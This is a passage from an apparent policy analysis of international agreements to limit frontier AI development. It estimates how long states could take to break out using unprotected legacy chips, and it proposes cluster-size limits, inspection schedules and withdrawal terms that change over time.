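| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2 | 25 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 3 | 11 years | 12 months | 24 months |

Making the chips twice as hard to defeat adds nothing to the breakout time in the first year after the mandate, but adds a full year after two years. If the protections hold for 12 months, the extra difficulty starts to add time about 19 months after the mandate.

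If the danger lies at a fixed level of capability, the legacy route remains the fastest way to break out. It would take 24 days on the mandate date, nine days a year later and about three days the year after that. To keep it at 24 days, governments would have to remove 63 per cent of the surviving old chips every year. Spending on tamper resistance would not lengthen breakout time until governments had removed nearly all the old chips.

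Delaying work on stronger protection would still be a mistake, because new chips would quickly outnumber the old ones. A year after the mandate in the fast-growth case, the world has nearly three protected H100e for every surviving legacy one. If a state then found a flaw that unlocked all the protected chips, the unprotected stock would almost quadruple. Chips made with weak protection may become a second legacy stock, because an update can't replace their circuits.

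The early protections will probably be weak. Aarne and Petrie do not expect the first secure enclosures to be tamper-proof against an owner with unrestricted access, so they want inspectors to check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering. O'Gara and colleagues list defence against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an unsolved research problem. Engineers would therefore have to start on stronger protections well before the legacy route stopped being the fastest.

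A violator could also use old and new chips together. Aarne and Petrie note that a violator might take a powerful model out of the protected system by compromising a single device, whereas breaking the rules on AI development would require compromising many. A state that stole a finished model this way could adapt and run it on legacy chips, so F would be only a small fraction of the computation needed to train the model. In this case, stronger security on new chips would help from the first day, even though the violator did all of its forbidden computing on old ones.

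### Rules that change with time

If legacy chips are most dangerous soon after the mandate, an agreement could begin with strict rules and relax them as the old chips lose importance. The breakout formula can turn this into a schedule. Suppose governments want any unmonitored cluster of unprotected chips to need at least two years to complete the forbidden programme. Solving the formula for N in each year gives the largest unmonitored cluster they could allow.

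| Years after the mandate | Largest unmonitored cluster if the danger moves with the frontier | Largest unmonitored cluster if the danger stays at a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67,000 H100e | 67,000 H100e |
| 1 | 330,000 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 1.7 million | 7,400 |
| 3 | 8.3 million | 2,500 |

The two schedules start at the same limit, then one rises and the other falls. By the third year, the higher limit is more than 3,000 times the lower one. In practice, the limit would have to be lower than in either column, because an owner could combine several clusters that were each just small enough.

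Governments will not know at the start which column is right, so they could begin with a strict limit and raise it only when they have evidence that this is safe. Aarne and Petrie would tighten the limits if the danger proved greater than expected, and would allow larger unprotected clusters if oversight worked very well or particular capabilities turned out to be less dangerous. They add that nothing could force a country with its own chip factories to accept a tighter limit, so states would have to keep negotiating. Raising a strict limit should be easier to negotiate than lowering a loose one, because it lets owners use chips they already have instead of taking chips away.

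Inspections could also become less frequent over time. In the moving-frontier example, an open violator's programme takes 24 days on the mandate date, so inspectors would need to be in the declared data centres all the time. A year later, it takes 4.5 months. Visits every three months would then detect a violation at least six weeks before the programme finished, even if it began the day after a visit. AI Frontiers warns that uncertainty about AI progress would make it difficult to choose the right interval between inspections, so the interval should be shorter than this calculation allows.

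The available technology is also a reason to start verification with people and move towards devices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that inspectors could start counting chips by their unique identifiers within a year and that two sides could jointly monitor the gates and perimeters of data centres within two. Secure enclosures and protected chips take longer. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around verification on or beside the chip until researchers make substantial progress, whereas staff interviews and whistleblower programmes need relatively little preparation. They add that insecure chips may need replacing if verification relies on features built into the chip. Inspectors could visit less often as tested devices replaced earlier arrangements.

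Some rules have to tighten in stages over the first few weeks because inspectors cannot be everywhere at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers an option in which states would bring data centres above 100,000 H100e under control within 10 days and those above 10,000 H100e within the following 30 days. The paper acknowledges that this would give states more opportunity to hide chips at the smaller sites. Requiring owners to declare every site on the first day, and staging only the inspections, would remove some of that opportunity.

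Strict early rules could be expensive enough to prevent an agreement altogether. In Gan's main example, cooperation can last for 18.9 months before the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs more than a country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Gan's numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that an inspection system designed for the worst year should have a date on which it becomes cheaper. They also show that setting this date too early is dangerous, because monitoring would have to become stricter every year if the protections on new chips failed and the violator's compute kept growing as a result.

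Withdrawal terms could also change over time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that withdrawal clauses usually require a period of notice and can also require an explanation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, asks a departing state to disclose the extraordinary events behind its decision. A state that gave six months' notice and then began a 24-day programme would leave the others almost seven months to respond, but one that ignored the clause would leave them only 24 days. Long notice is therefore most useful in the early years, against a government that still cares about appearing to follow the rules.

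A fixed end date could undo some of these gains. The same paper warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse can use its last months to prepare for faster development. For a state with legacy chips, those preparations would reduce the first term of the breakout formula to almost zero. If the dangerous level of capability rises with the frontier, negotiators could limit the damage by setting the end date a few years after the mandate, when the old chips can no longer keep up. If that level stays fixed, each added year makes the old chips more useful when the agreement ends.
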